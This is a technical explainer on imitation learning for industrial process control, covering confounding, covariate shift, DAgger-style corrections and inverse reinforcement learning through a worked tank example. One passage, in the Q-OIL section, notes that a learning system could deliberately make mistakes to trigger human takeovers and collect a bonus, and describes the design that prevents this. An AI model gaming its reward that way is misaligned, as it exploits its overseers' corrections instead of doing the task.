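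Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim studied in 2020 when such imitation is possible, and Kumor and others published a test for sequences of actions in 2021. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes how the test works. The engineer draws a diagram of what influences what, including hidden causes. For each action, the test looks for a set of recorded signals that would leave the action's own effect as its only connection to the final outcome. For the pump, the alarm is enough because it explains every extra closing. Once the alarm is accounted for, the hidden rattle no longer links the operator's moves to the pump's breakdowns. If some action that affects the outcome has no such set, the engineer can't rely on copying from this log to produce the operator's results.

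Engineers can also use the test to identify signals to leave out. Tagor and colleagues simulated the four-legged "ant" finding its way through a maze in the wind. The expert knew which way the robot was facing, but the copy had only a compass that the wind disturbed. In the recordings, an east wind might push the compass reading towards east while the expert turned right to compensate. A copy would learn to turn right whenever the compass pointed east, and would turn into a wall when the wind changed. The compass reading has no effect on anything else in the maze, so the test excludes it and keeps the robot's position, joint angles and speeds.

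A second set of mazes used a humanoid robot, with earth tremors instead of wind and a vibration sensor instead of a compass. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the goal after the wind or tremors changed.

| Maze | Expert | Plain cloning | Cloning without the misleading sensor | Best copy without the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 0 | 77.9 | 90.7 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 0 | 39.8 | 58.9 |
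| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The best copies also practised in the maze, with rewards for behaving like the expert. This helped on longer routes, where small errors had more time to build up. The last row is weak evidence, because even the expert rarely reached the goal.

Before the wind changed, copies that used the compass did as well as the others, and sometimes better, so a trial under the same conditions as the recordings would not have shown the problem. Tagor and colleagues could exclude the right sensor because they had built the simulation and knew its diagram. Engineers usually know what a plant's sensors measure and how its pipes connect, but it is much harder to draw a diagram that includes everything an operator hears or is told.

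### Using an earlier reading

A hidden influence can also distort what the copy learns about the recorded signals. Suppose the operator of a neighboring unit phones the tank's operator at every step to ask for a little more or less steam. Each call shifts the tank operator's current move and the next one by the same amount, and the shift is up as often as it is down. The tank's operator otherwise follows u = −0.8x, and nothing else disturbs the tank.

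If someone calls for more steam, the operator opens the valve further and the tank warms up. At the next reading, the operator is still opening the valve further than usual because of the same call. The log therefore tends to show a warm tank with a valve that is more open than −0.8x would make it. A learner without data on the calls will underestimate how much the operator cares about heat. Behaviour cloning gives a gain of 0.4, half the true figure, however long the log is.

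An instrumental variable can remove this error. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions it must meet. It must be related to the signal the operator responds to, have no direct effect on the operator's action, and be independent of the hidden influence. In this example, the previous temperature qualifies because it helps determine the current temperature, the operator doesn't respond to it directly, and the tank had reached it before any call that affects the current move.

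The calculation uses two regressions. The first predicts each temperature from the one before, so its predictions leave out the part of the change that came from the latest call. The second fits the operator's moves to these predicted temperatures instead of the recorded ones, and gives the correct gain of 0.8.

If each call affects three moves instead of two, the previous temperature is no longer suitable, because the oldest call affecting the current move has already changed that temperature. The engineer has to use the reading before that one.

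| Each call affects | Gain from ordinary cloning | Using the previous temperature | Using the temperature before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 moves | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

An earlier method by Swamy and others always used the previous situation, and Zeng and colleagues found that it did much worse when the hidden influence lasted longer than the method assumed. They therefore propose using the data to find the right reading. For each candidate reading, their program estimates a policy and calculates the part of the expert's actions that the policy doesn't explain. If the reading is suitable, the unexplained part is independent of it.

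In a linear system like the tank, this check works only if some of the random influences don't follow a bell curve. If they all do, every candidate passes, and the engineer couldn't tell from the log that 0.56 was wrong and 0.80 was right. The mathematical guarantee also assumes unlimited data.

Even a perfect result recovers only the operator's response to temperature. The copy still doesn't learn how to respond to a phone call, which may have come because the unit next door needed the steam.

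### Treating its own moves as evidence

Some copies are sequence models, which predict the next move from the whole history of readings and moves. Such a model can use the operator's past moves as clues to a hidden cause. This works well on recordings but can go wrong when the model is in control, as Ortega and colleagues described in 2021.

Suppose the pump now rattles throughout 10% of shifts. During those shifts, the operator closes the valve an extra time in 80% of steps. On quiet shifts, the operator does so in 5% of steps, for other reasons. The copy's inputs don't include the pump's sound, and the rattle doesn't affect the temperature.

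Before the operator has done anything, the chance that this is a rattling shift is 10%. If the operator's first move includes an extra closing, Bayes' rule raises that chance to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%

A second extra closing in a row raises it to 97%. A good sequence model will learn these odds from the log and use them to predict the next move.

| Extra closings so far | Chance of a rattling shift, if the operator made them | Chance that the operator closes the valve again | Chance of a rattling shift, if the copy made them |
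|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 64% | 53% | 10% |
| 2 | 97% | 77% | 10% |

The operator could hear the pump, so the operator's extra closings of the valve are evidence that it was rattling. The copy can't hear the pump, so its own closings carry no such information. But it has learned only what tends to follow a closing in the recordings, where the operator made every closing, so it responds to its own in the same way. If it chooses its moves according to the odds it learned, it will make an extra closing at the first step of about one shift in eight. After that, it is more likely than not to close the valve again, and two closings in a row make a third very likely, even if the pump is silent. When the pump is rattling, the copy is no more likely to start closing the valve than on any other shift, so it will usually do too little.

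This copy has learned the right rule for predicting the operator, unlike the copy that repeats its last move because two rules fit the log equally well. Neither a better fit nor a longer log would help. The training data would have to include moves that the copy made itself. If the copy closes the valve on a quiet shift and the operator then shows what they would do next, they will usually leave the valve alone. With enough examples like this, the copy can learn that its own closings give no information about the pump. It still can't detect when the pump is rattling without a microphone.

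## Why do small errors grow once the copy is in control?

Even a copy that responds to the right signal makes small mistakes. When the copy is tested on recordings, these mistakes don't affect the next reading, which depends on the operator's move. Once the copy controls the tank, the next reading depends on the copy's own move. A slightly wrong move leads to a slightly unusual temperature, for which the log has fewer examples, so the next move may be worse. Researchers call this difference between the situations a copy meets and those in its training record "covariate shift".

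### One mistake in a hundred steps

Take a job of 100 steps and a copy with a 1% chance of a wrong move at each step. Assume that it can never recover, so the first wrong move and every step after it count as bad. The chance that the copy is still on track after t steps is 0.99ᵗ, so the expected number of bad steps is

(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

If the copy could recover from each mistake at once, it would average only one bad step.

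| Length of the job | Bad steps if the copy recovers at once | Bad steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 steps | 0.2 | 2 |
| 100 steps | 1 | 37 |
| 200 steps | 2 | 114 |

Doubling a job from 10 steps to 20 roughly quadruples the damage in the last column. The damage grows more slowly for longer jobs only because most of the steps are already bad.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit of this kind. Write T for the number of steps and ε for the copy's average error rate in the situations the operator visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the copy follows the operator's path, so the chance of a first mistake at any step is at most the error rate there. Over the whole job, the chance of any mistake is therefore at most Tε. After a mistake, the worst outcome is a cost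 of 1 at every step, or T in total. Multiplying the two gives

extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

For the 100-step job the limit is 100, the worst possible score, so it guarantees nothing here. The actual loss was 37, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems do reach the limit. For example, a copy might be wrong only 0.1% of the time on average but make all its mistakes at the first of 100 steps, where its error rate is 10%. One run in ten then loses all 100 steps, so the average loss is 10, which equals the limit of 100² × 0.001.

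Ross and colleagues also prove a smaller limit, uTε, where u is the most that one wrong move can add to the cost if the operator takes over straight afterwards. If the operator can quickly correct the mistake, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the job's length. If the mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the limit is quadratic again. The ε here is also harder to obtain, because it is the error rate in situations that the copy itself reaches, which the operator's log may not contain.

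### What the tank does with an error

Whether an error grows depends on the process as well as the copy. Suppose a copy has learned the operator's rule but always opens the valve 1 point too far. The tank's equation becomes

x' = x + 0.5(−0.8x + 1) = 0.6x + 0.5

The tank starts at the setpoint and is 0.5 degrees too hot after one step, 0.8 after two, and 0.98 after three. Although the copy is wrong at every step, the temperature settles at 1.25 degrees too hot, where the copy's normal response closes the valve by 1 point and cancels the error.

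A second copy has learned from a quiet period in which the deviation never exceeded 2 degrees. It chooses each move by finding the most similar situation in the log. Up to 2 degrees, it matches the operator perfectly. Above that, it repeats the largest move in the log, which closes the valve by 1.6 points. Then an upstream change starts adding 1 degree per step. The operator would let the deviation settle at 2.5 degrees, where closing the valve by 2 points removes the added degree at each step. The copy can remove only 0.8 degrees per step, so once the deviation passes 2 degrees, it grows by 0.2 degrees per step.

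| Steps since the change | Deviation with the operator | Deviation with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 21.4 |

Because the deviation keeps rising, its running total grows roughly with the square of the time. A straight-line rule fitted to the same quiet log would have worked, because it would have extended −0.8x to higher temperatures. This success would have been partly luck, since the log doesn't show what the operator does above 2 degrees. The operator might have shut the valve completely at 4 degrees.

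The danger is greater if the liquid reacts and gives off more heat as it warms. Suppose the tank's equation is x' = 1.2x + 0.5u, with no other disturbance. The operator's rule still shrinks each deviation to 80% of its previous size. The copy that stops at 1.6 points can bring the tank back from 3.9 degrees too hot, but not from 4.1. From 4.1 degrees, the excess over 4 grows by 20% at every step, and after 30 steps the tank is about 28 degrees too hot.

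### Why good operators leave few examples of recovery

A good operator rarely lets the tank reach higher temperatures, so there are few chances to record what the operator does there, which would seem to be the remedy. The table shows how often a reading in the original tank would be more than 5 degrees off target. The figures are for one reading a minute and random disturbances that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree.

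| Operator's gain | Typical deviation | A reading more than 5 degrees off target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 degrees | Every 6 hours |
| 0.8 | 1.25 degrees | Every 11 days |
| 2 | 1 degree | Every 3.3 years |

An owner who chose the steadiest operator as the teacher would get the log with the fewest recoveries. Recording for longer would mostly add readings near the setpoint.

Ross and colleagues saw this effect in the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, where a planning program served as the expert. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The copy sometimes ended up pressed against one, and it had no example of how to get out. More recordings of the expert didn't help, because none of them showed the expert stuck.

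Careful behaviour can still provide some information about the danger. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) used a small grid with a cliff along one side. At each move, a player could give up some reward to be more careful, making an accidental step in the wrong direction less likely. Without data on these choices, a standard method learned from 10,000 computer-generated runs that there was a cliff, but badly underestimated the penalty for falling. With that data, 100 runs by a computer expert were enough to learn that a fall was catastrophic. Ten runs by one of the researchers were also enough, though the estimates varied considerably.

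The tank's operator might similarly make smaller moves and check the thermometer more often near a dangerous temperature. A system could infer the danger from this, but it would still have no example of how to return an overheated tank to a safe temperature, because Hanslope and Aitchison's method infers how bad an outcome is, not how to recover from it.

### NTT's correction for a chemical reactor

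NTT Communications, which sells software that imitates chemical-plant operators, has studied covariate shift in a simulated continuous stirred-tank reactor, a vessel that mixes its contents while ingredients flow in and product flows out. Katashima, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Industrial Plant Automation with Behavioral Cloning and Its Calibration* that the copy had trouble in conditions missing from the demonstrations. They then added a correction to the copy's output, proportional to the distance from the target.

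In the tank, such a correction might close the valve by an extra 0.2 points for every degree the liquid is too hot. Under the steady disturbance, the liquid controlled by the copy that stops at 1.6 points would then settle at 2 degrees too hot instead of heating up indefinitely. At that temperature, the copy contributes 1.6 points and the correction 0.4, which together remove 1 degree per step.

The experiment's public abstract contains no figures, so readers can't tell from it how far the reactor moved from the recorded conditions, how strong the correction was or how much it helped. It also doesn't specify whether the demonstrations came from a person.

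A patent application from the same company, now called NTT Docomo Business, describes the design in more detail (藤井 and 伊藤, 2026, *Calibration device, calibration method, and calibration program*). According to the application, a copy can lose accuracy when the seasons change, equipment ages, production volume changes or someone repairs a machine. These shifts come from the plant, so they would occur even if the copy had made no mistakes. The device averages the recent deviation from the target, multiplies that average by a fixed factor and adds the result to the copy's recommendation. It can also limit the size of the correction.

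Averaging and limiting suit the processes where the company uses imitation. The application explains that people often control a process by hand because a long delay between each move and its effect can make ordinary automatic control unsuitable. With such a delay, a strong proportional correction would keep closing the valve before the first closing had taken effect, and then overshoot.

The limit also restricts how large a shift the device can handle. If the tank's correction were limited to 0.3 points, the copy and the correction together would close the valve by at most 1.9 points. The same disturbance would still raise the temperature, but by 0.05 degrees per step instead of 0.2.

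### When are more recordings enough?

The quadratic limit treats the error rate as fixed, but longer jobs also produce longer recordings. With n recordings of T steps each, the copy has nT examples. If its error rate falls in proportion to the number of examples, then ε = c/(nT) for some constant c, and the limit becomes

T² × c/(nT) = cT/n

The total error now grows in proportion to the length of the job, and doubling the number of recordings halves it. Theorists made this argument rigorous in 2024. It applies if the operator uses the same rule throughout, the copy's model can represent that rule, and training rewards the copy for giving a high probability to each recorded action. They also found that, without further assumptions, questioning the operator interactively cannot guarantee a better result than plain cloning.

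This reasoning suits moves that are either right or wrong, such as switching a pump on. A valve position is continuous, so a copy will almost never match the operator's setting exactly. Whether these small errors grow depends on how the process responds to them.

Suppose the tank's log contains only deviations of about 0.01 degrees, and the copy has learned a gain of 5 from them. Its moves differ from the operator's by only about 0.04 points. But when the copy is in control, each step flips the deviation's sign and makes it 1.5 times as large, so a deviation of 0.01 degrees grows to about 33 degrees after 20 steps.

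A log with a wider range of temperatures would rule out a gain of 5. Theorists showed in 2025 that in other processes, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the job, even when the process settles by itself and the expert is smooth and consistent. This happens to any copy that chooses a single move based on the current situation and varies its moves smoothly, if the recordings cover too narrow a range. A copy can avoid this by planning several moves at once.

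Robot developers had already found that planning several moves at a time helps. Park and Levine (2026) investigated why in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, using simulated robot arms and programs designed to move like people. These programs could generate fresh demonstrations throughout training, so a shortage of recordings couldn't explain any failure. Copies that chose one move at a time still failed almost completely on two basic tasks. Copies that planned 25 moves, about half a second's worth, and carried them all out before taking a new observation did much better.

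One explanation is that a copy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to go wrong. Park and Levine tested this with a copy that acted at every step but used a reading up to nine steps old, chosen at random. It made as many decisions as the failing copy, yet performed well, though not as well as the copy that planned 25 moves. Accumulating errors may therefore explain only part of the failure.

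The other explanation is that the demonstrations follow a plan that the current situation doesn't reveal. When the demonstrating program instead chose a new plan at every step, the gap between the two kinds of copy shrank but didn't disappear. A hidden plan may also explain why unlimited data didn't help, since a copy that sees only the current situation cannot represent a rule that depends on that plan. Giving the copy past readings made the results worse, possibly because it relied on the last action.

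Park and Levine also rescaled the inputs without changing the information in them. The resulting copies had nearly identical errors on recordings but quite different success rates. The copies' errors in situations they reached themselves predicted performance better than their errors on recordings, though still imperfectly. The programs only approximate human behaviour, so these results need confirming with recordings of people.

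Planning ahead also has a drawback in a plant. If the tank's copy plans five moves to correct a 5-degree deviation, and a batch of cold feed then cools the liquid by 4 degrees, the copy will keep closing the valve. By the time it next reads the temperature, the tank will be about 3.6 degrees too cold.

### Asking the operator about the copy's situations

If the copy's own mistakes lead it into unfamiliar situations, its training can include those situations. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

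1. Record the operator at work and train a first copy.
2. Let the copy run the process, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the operator what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new copy on everything, and return to step 2.

After several rounds, the engineer keeps the copy that performs best in a test. The operator can also control the process part of the time in the early rounds, when the copies are still poor.

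In the tank, the first copy lets the temperature climb past 2 degrees. After about 18 steps the temperature reaches 5 degrees, and the engineer asks the operator what they would have done in the situations along the way. The operator would have closed the valve by 2.4 points at 3 degrees and by 4 points at 5 degrees. With these answers in its data, the next copy can make the 2-point move needed to stop the temperature rising, and the tank settles close to 2.5 degrees.

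Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game in which a kart could fall off a track floating in space. The copy learned from a person's driving and used a linear rule to turn an image of 25 by 19 pixels into a steering angle. Training on more of the person's laps didn't reduce falls, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed a recovery. With DAgger, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. The kart almost never fell after five rounds and never after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which chose at random among several policies, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In the *Mario* experiment, copies trained with DAgger also learned to free themselves from obstacles.

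The mathematical guarantee is that, after enough rounds, at least one of the copies has an extra cost of about uTε, where ε is now the error rate of the best single rule for all the situations collected. If the copy's model is too simple to match the operator in all of them, ε stays high however many rounds there are. If one wrong move can ruin the whole job, u is large, which makes the guarantee weak.

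### Taking over the controls

With DAgger, the operator must name the right move while the copy is in control, which is hard for a skill that people exercise by reflex. In more recent systems, the operator watches the copy and takes over when necessary. A variant called HG-DAgger trains only on the original demonstrations and the operator's actions during these takeovers.

*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) used HG-DAgger to train robots for eight tasks, two of them in simulation. The operator held a pair of motorised arms that followed the robot's planned movements, and could take control by touching a grip. Each robot went through four rounds of 25 runs, with retraining after every round. For comparison, the researchers trained the same first copy on 100 additional demonstrations instead.

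| Task | First copy | With 100 more demonstrations | With 100 corrected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging a mug | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Preparing breakfast bowls | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Opening a fridge and picking up a radio (simulated) | 39.6% | 30.4% | 90% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 25.6% | 58.3% | 93.9% |

Each real-robot result comes from 25 test runs, so small differences between tasks mean little. But corrections beat extra demonstrations on every task. The corrections showed the robot what to do where it was failing, whereas many of the extra demonstrations repeated things it could already do.

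Retraining between rounds helped too. On the simulated fridge task, four rounds of 25 runs led to 90% success, compared with 80% for a single batch of 100. A copy trained on its own moves can also learn to repeat its mistakes. In a simulated task with strawberries, training on everything in the runs, including the robot's own moves, gave 10.8% success, compared with 92.8% for HG-DAgger.

Over the four rounds, operators' time in control fell by an average of 72% per run. Someone still had to watch every run, and the researchers didn't measure that time, so this figure isn't the total labour saved.

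HG-DAgger treats a correction as the right move, but people's corrections can be poor. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people supervising simulated robots in 24 training runs. The participants tended to step in when progress had stalled rather than at the first bad move, and their corrections were worse than their ordinary demonstrations. Some also used a different strategy from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side.

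Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore used corrections as suggestions within reinforcement learning. Their system receives a reward for completing the task and a bonus for the moves a person made during a takeover, which encourages it to explore similar moves. However, the system could learn to make mistakes that prompt a takeover, because they bring the bonus closer. To prevent this, one network estimates the long-term value of each situation from the task reward alone, and a second adds the bonus only to the corrected moves. The bonus has less influence as people intervene less often.

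On three tasks with a real robot arm, the method had success rates 10–50% higher than its rivals and needed almost 30% less human effort. It also improved a large pretrained robot model, which then put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 attempts, while the best rival method never completed the task. The model poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of ten attempts, compared with 30% for the rival.

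HG-DAgger did worse than Q-OIL when real people supervised the simulated robots, despite its success in Ai and colleagues' experiments. The quality of the corrections may explain part of the difference. In Ai and colleagues' simulated tasks, a person decided when to intervene but a planning program made the corrective movements. But their real robots learned from human corrections, so good human corrections can evidently be enough. Unlike HG-DAgger, Q-OIL needs a signal that the task has succeeded, which is much harder to define for a week of stable production than for putting a bottle in a pocket.

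### What corrections would cost in a plant

Neither robot study estimates the cost of corrections in a running plant, but they would take much longer to collect there. The real household tasks in Ai and colleagues' study took about 83 seconds each, so 100 runs would take a little over two hours, plus the time to reset the room. If each run lasted 100 hours, as in the simulated reactor study by Imperial College and Shell, 100 runs would take nearly 14 months.

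The process also has to drift under the copy's control before an operator can demonstrate a recovery. In the tank under the steady disturbance, an operator who waits until the deviation reaches 5 degrees will record useful valve moves of −4, −3.2 and −2.7 points as it falls from 5 degrees to 4 and then 3.4. But the owner has to accept more than a dozen steps of overheated product first. An operator who takes over at 3 degrees protects more of the product, but records nothing about what to do at 5. Careful supervision therefore produces too few examples of large deviations, just as careful operation does.

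Bainbridge observed that operators also need time to get a feel for the plant before a shift. A supervisor who takes over without that preparation may make a poor correction, which the copy then learns.

藤井 and 伊藤's patent application describes a less risky arrangement, called guidance mode, in which the copy only recommends a setting and the operator decides what to do. Each rejected recommendation provides an example of a mistake and its correction without the mistake affecting the plant. But the operator still determines which situations the plant reaches. A copy could agree with the operator 99% of the time in guidance mode and still drift away once the company switches to autopilot, because the agreement rate, like the ε in the quadratic limit, is measured on the operator's path.

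Engineers could also create recoveries deliberately while the operator is in control. Ai and colleagues mention DART, an earlier method that disturbs the demonstrator's actions during recording so that the log includes more corrections. In the tank, an engineer could heat the liquid to 5 degrees above the setpoint and let the operator bring it back, which would record the operator's responses at 5 degrees, 3, 1.8 and so on. Each exercise would spoil some product, and someone would have to guess which disturbances the copy will face. Engineers would have to use a simulator for a situation as dangerous as a runaway reaction.

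## Can the operator's goal be worked out from the record?

If the tank never got more than 5 degrees too hot in the record, a controller trained to copy the operator has no recorded move to follow when the tank is 10 degrees too hot. A controller given the operator's goal could calculate a move. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer that goal from the record.

The operator's goal is easiest to infer if they always act in the best way to achieve it. Real operators make mistakes and hold false beliefs about the plant, and even a perfect operator's record can fit more than one goal.

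### From a gain to a cost

Control engineers usually start with a cost function and calculate the best control rule. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman posed the reverse problem of finding the cost functions for which a given rule is best. Engineers call this inverse optimal control.

For the tank, suppose the operator pays a cost of qx² + u² at every step and wants the smallest total. The unknown q is the price of a temperature error relative to a valve move. Write px² for the total cost of bringing the tank back from a deviation of x by the best route. The operator then chooses the valve move u that minimises

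qx² + u² + p(x + 0.5u)²

which is the cost of this step plus the cost of recovering from wherever the step leaves the tank. Setting the slope with respect to u to zero gives a gain of p/(2 + 0.5p). The record shows a gain of 0.8, so p must be 8/3. With u = −0.8x, the whole expression has to equal px², which gives

q + 0.64 + 0.36p = p

and therefore q = 16/15. The operator's rule is the best one for the cost (16/15)x² + u².

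Some control rules don't minimise any cost of the form qx² + u². The formula for the gain stays below 2 for every positive p, so an operator who overshoots with a gain of 3 can't be minimising a cost of this form.

Suc and Bratko applied the idea to recorded operators in 1997. According to Price and Boutilier's *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011), Suc and Bratko first built a model of the system, then solved for the table of cost weights that would produce the recorded control. Ng and Russell took a related approach in 2000, in the paper that formally set out inverse reinforcement learning, but they worked on problems with discrete situations and actions instead of continuous readings.

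Skalse and Abate (2024) recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell already knew more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. In the extreme case, the reward is zero for everything. Every rule is then equally good, so this reward explains any log.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

In 2008, Ziebart and others proposed a method that rules out a cost function that is zero everywhere. It assumes that the operator usually makes the best move, sometimes a slightly worse one, and almost never a much worse one. If nothing mattered to the operator, the valve moves would be random, but the logged moves aren't.

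The method is called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Entropy measures how varied the operator's choices are. The method models an operator who wants a high reward but also keeps their choices as varied as possible. Economists use the same formula to model people who pick the best option but also respond to passing influences that the observer can't see.

The method works as follows:

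1. Choose a formula for the cost with unknown weights, such as qx² + ru².
2. Guess the weights, then calculate the total future cost of every possible move in every situation.
3. Turn these costs into probabilities, making each move's probability proportional to exp(−total future cost).
4. Check how probable the recorded moves are under this model, and change the weights to make them more probable.
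5. Return to step 2 with the new weights, and stop when the fit no longer improves.

If the cost is (16/15)x² + u² and the tank is 5 degrees too hot, the best move is −4 points. A move of −3 points adds 1.67 to the total future cost, so it is exp(−1.67), or 19%, as likely as the best move. A move of −2 points adds 6.67 and is about 0.1% as likely.

For example, the search can hold q at 16/15 and start with a guess of 3 for r, the penalty on moving the valve. The best gain is then 0.51, so the model moves the valve less than the operator did, and r must be lowered. An r of 0.5 gives a gain of 1.02, which is too high. An r of 1 gives 0.8, which matches the record.

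The search finds a single answer here because the engineer chose a formula in step 1 that allows only two terms. A less restrictive formula would have allowed other answers.

### Different costs, same behaviour

Adding 10 to the cost of every step doesn't change which actions are best for the tank's operator, because the extra 10 applies whatever they do. (In a task that ends, such as landing an aircraft, a constant cost per second would encourage the pilot to finish sooner.) Multiplying the whole cost by a positive number also leaves the best actions unchanged. The formula x² + 0.9375u², given earlier for this operator, is the cost above multiplied by 15/16.

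A third change, harder to spot, adds 2x'² − 2x² to the original cost, which is twice the square of the next deviation minus twice the square of the current one. As the tank cools from 5 degrees too hot to 3 and then 1.8, the first two additions are −32 and −11.5. The 2x'² in each addition cancels the −2x² in the next, so the additions total −50 over the whole recovery. The total is the same for every route from 5 degrees too hot back to the setpoint, so the change can't affect which route has the lowest total cost.

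Researchers call this potential shaping. In its general form, it adds

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward, where Φ can be any function of the situation and γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's. In the tank, γ is 1.

On this tank, the next deviation x' is x + 0.5u, so the addition can also be written as 2xu + 0.5u². The cost then becomes

(16/15)x² + 2xu + 1.5u²

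This objective penalizes valve movement more than before, but reduces the penalty when the move opposes the deviation. The best gain is still 0.8.

Now suppose deposits foul the valve and halve its effect, as the smaller valve did. The extra terms no longer cancel out over a recovery, and the remainder has the same effect as raising the penalty on valve movement by 25%. The best response under the new cost function is therefore gentler than under the original.

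| Cost per step | What it penalises | Best gain, clean valve | Best gain, fouled valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| (16/15)x² + u² | Temperature errors and valve moves | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| (16/15)x² + 2xu + 1.5u² | The same, with a refund for opposing the deviation | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| (5/3)(u + 0.8x)² | Departing from the operator's moves | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (20/3)(x' − 0.6x)² | Departing from the operator's temperature pattern | 0.8 | 1.6 |

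The third cost uses the same construction as the second, with 8/3 in place of 2. It penalises only departures from what the operator did. A system that inferred this cost through inverse reinforcement learning would end up copying the operator, which behaviour cloning does without inferring a cost. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives the general result that a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability of the operator's move always fits the record perfectly.

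The fourth cost function is the third rewritten in terms of temperatures. On the clean valve, moving by −0.8x is the same as bringing the deviation down to 60%, so no log from that valve can distinguish the two cost functions.

### What a perfect record can settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains when the data are unlimited. They use "partial identifiability" to mean that the data narrow down the possible rewards but leave more than one. Their proofs cover problems with a finite number of situations and actions, but the tank shows the same effects.

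If the operator always acts optimally, the record shows only which moves are best in each situation. Any reward that makes the same moves best fits the record equally well, including the operator's true reward after rescaling or potential shaping.

The log reveals more when the operator departs from the best move in the way the maximum-entropy model assumes. How often each worse move occurs then shows how much worse it is, which determines the scale of the reward. In the tank's original log of five readings, the moves differ from −0.8x by only about 0.08 points. Small deviations imply strong preferences under this model, so it would multiply the first cost in the table by about 50.

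Even then, two kinds of change to the reward remain possible. One is potential shaping. The other redistributes reward among the possible next situations while keeping the average the same for each situation and move. The third and fourth costs in the table differ in this second way.

As long as the plant stays the same, this remaining ambiguity doesn't harm control. Skalse and colleagues show that any reward consistent with the behaviour of either kind of operator leads to a policy that is optimal for the true reward. But they prove that this guarantee can disappear completely if the plant responds differently to the controls. Whatever values we choose for the situations and moves whose effects have changed, some reward takes those values on the new plant and still fits the old record perfectly. A result this strong requires the reward to be able to depend on the next situation, as the fourth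 cost does. But the first two costs don't depend on it, and they still differ on the fouled valve.

Engineers can remove the ambiguity by supplying a fact that the log doesn't contain. Economists often do this by fixing the reward of one reference action, such as doing nothing. For example, a well-known model of when to replace an engine sets one action's reward to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the approach to other known facts, such as the average reward in each situation. The method first estimates the operator's policy, then calculates the one reward that fits both the policy and the known fact.

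The fact has to be one on which the possible costs differ, though. In the tank, it would help to know the cost of opening the valve by one point at the setpoint, which is 1 under the first cost in the table and 1.5 under the second. Knowing the cost of leaving the valve alone would not help. It is (16/15)x² under both, because the temperature stays where it is and the added terms vanish. The method avoids this problem by assuming that future rewards count for less than present ones, but the tank's costs have no such discount.

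Asking the operator to compare short stretches of operation can also provide the missing information. Skalse and colleagues found that, in theory, enough such comparisons can fully determine the reward for everything that can happen on the plant. This requires the operator's chance of making a mistake to follow a particular formula based on how close the two stretches are in value.

Asking the operator one question could distinguish the tank's first two costs. Is it worse to open the valve by one point at the setpoint, or to leave it alone when the tank is 1.1 degrees off? The first cost assigns 1 to the valve move and 1.29 to the temperature error, so the error is worse. The second assigns 1.5 and 1.29, which gives the opposite answer. But the operator would have to judge one step without considering what comes next, and good operators always think ahead. Comparing complete recoveries from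 the same starting temperature would be more natural, but potential shaping adds the same amount to each recovery, so the answers would not distinguish the two costs.

### Acting without knowing which cost is right

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most existing methods pick one reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They propose keeping every reward that fits the data, which they call the feasible set, and choosing the decision whose worst outcome across that set is the least bad.

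Suppose the feasible set for the fouled tank contains only the first two costs. If the first cost is true but the controller uses the second cost's gain of 0.82, this raises the cost of each recovery by about 0.5% more than necessary. The opposite mistake adds about 2.4%. A gain of about 0.86 cuts the worst extra cost to roughly a quarter of what it would be with either of the other gains. The difference between the two costs is real but too small to matter much in practice.

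Finding one gain that works well under every cost function in the set is much harder if the set includes the fourth, which might belong to an operator protecting the product from abrupt or slow temperature changes. A gain of 0.86 leaves 78% of each deviation after one step, but this operator wants 60%. A gain of 1.6 would satisfy that operator but increase the first cost function's value for recoveries by about 21%.

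Lazzati and Metelli also use the size of the worst case to measure how uninformative the data are for the task. If the worst case is too large, no choice of controller is safe enough, and the engineer needs more information or has to accept a weaker guarantee. This measure is more useful than knowing that several rewards fit the data, which is nearly always true. But so far their algorithm can only be used to judge how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, not to design a controller.

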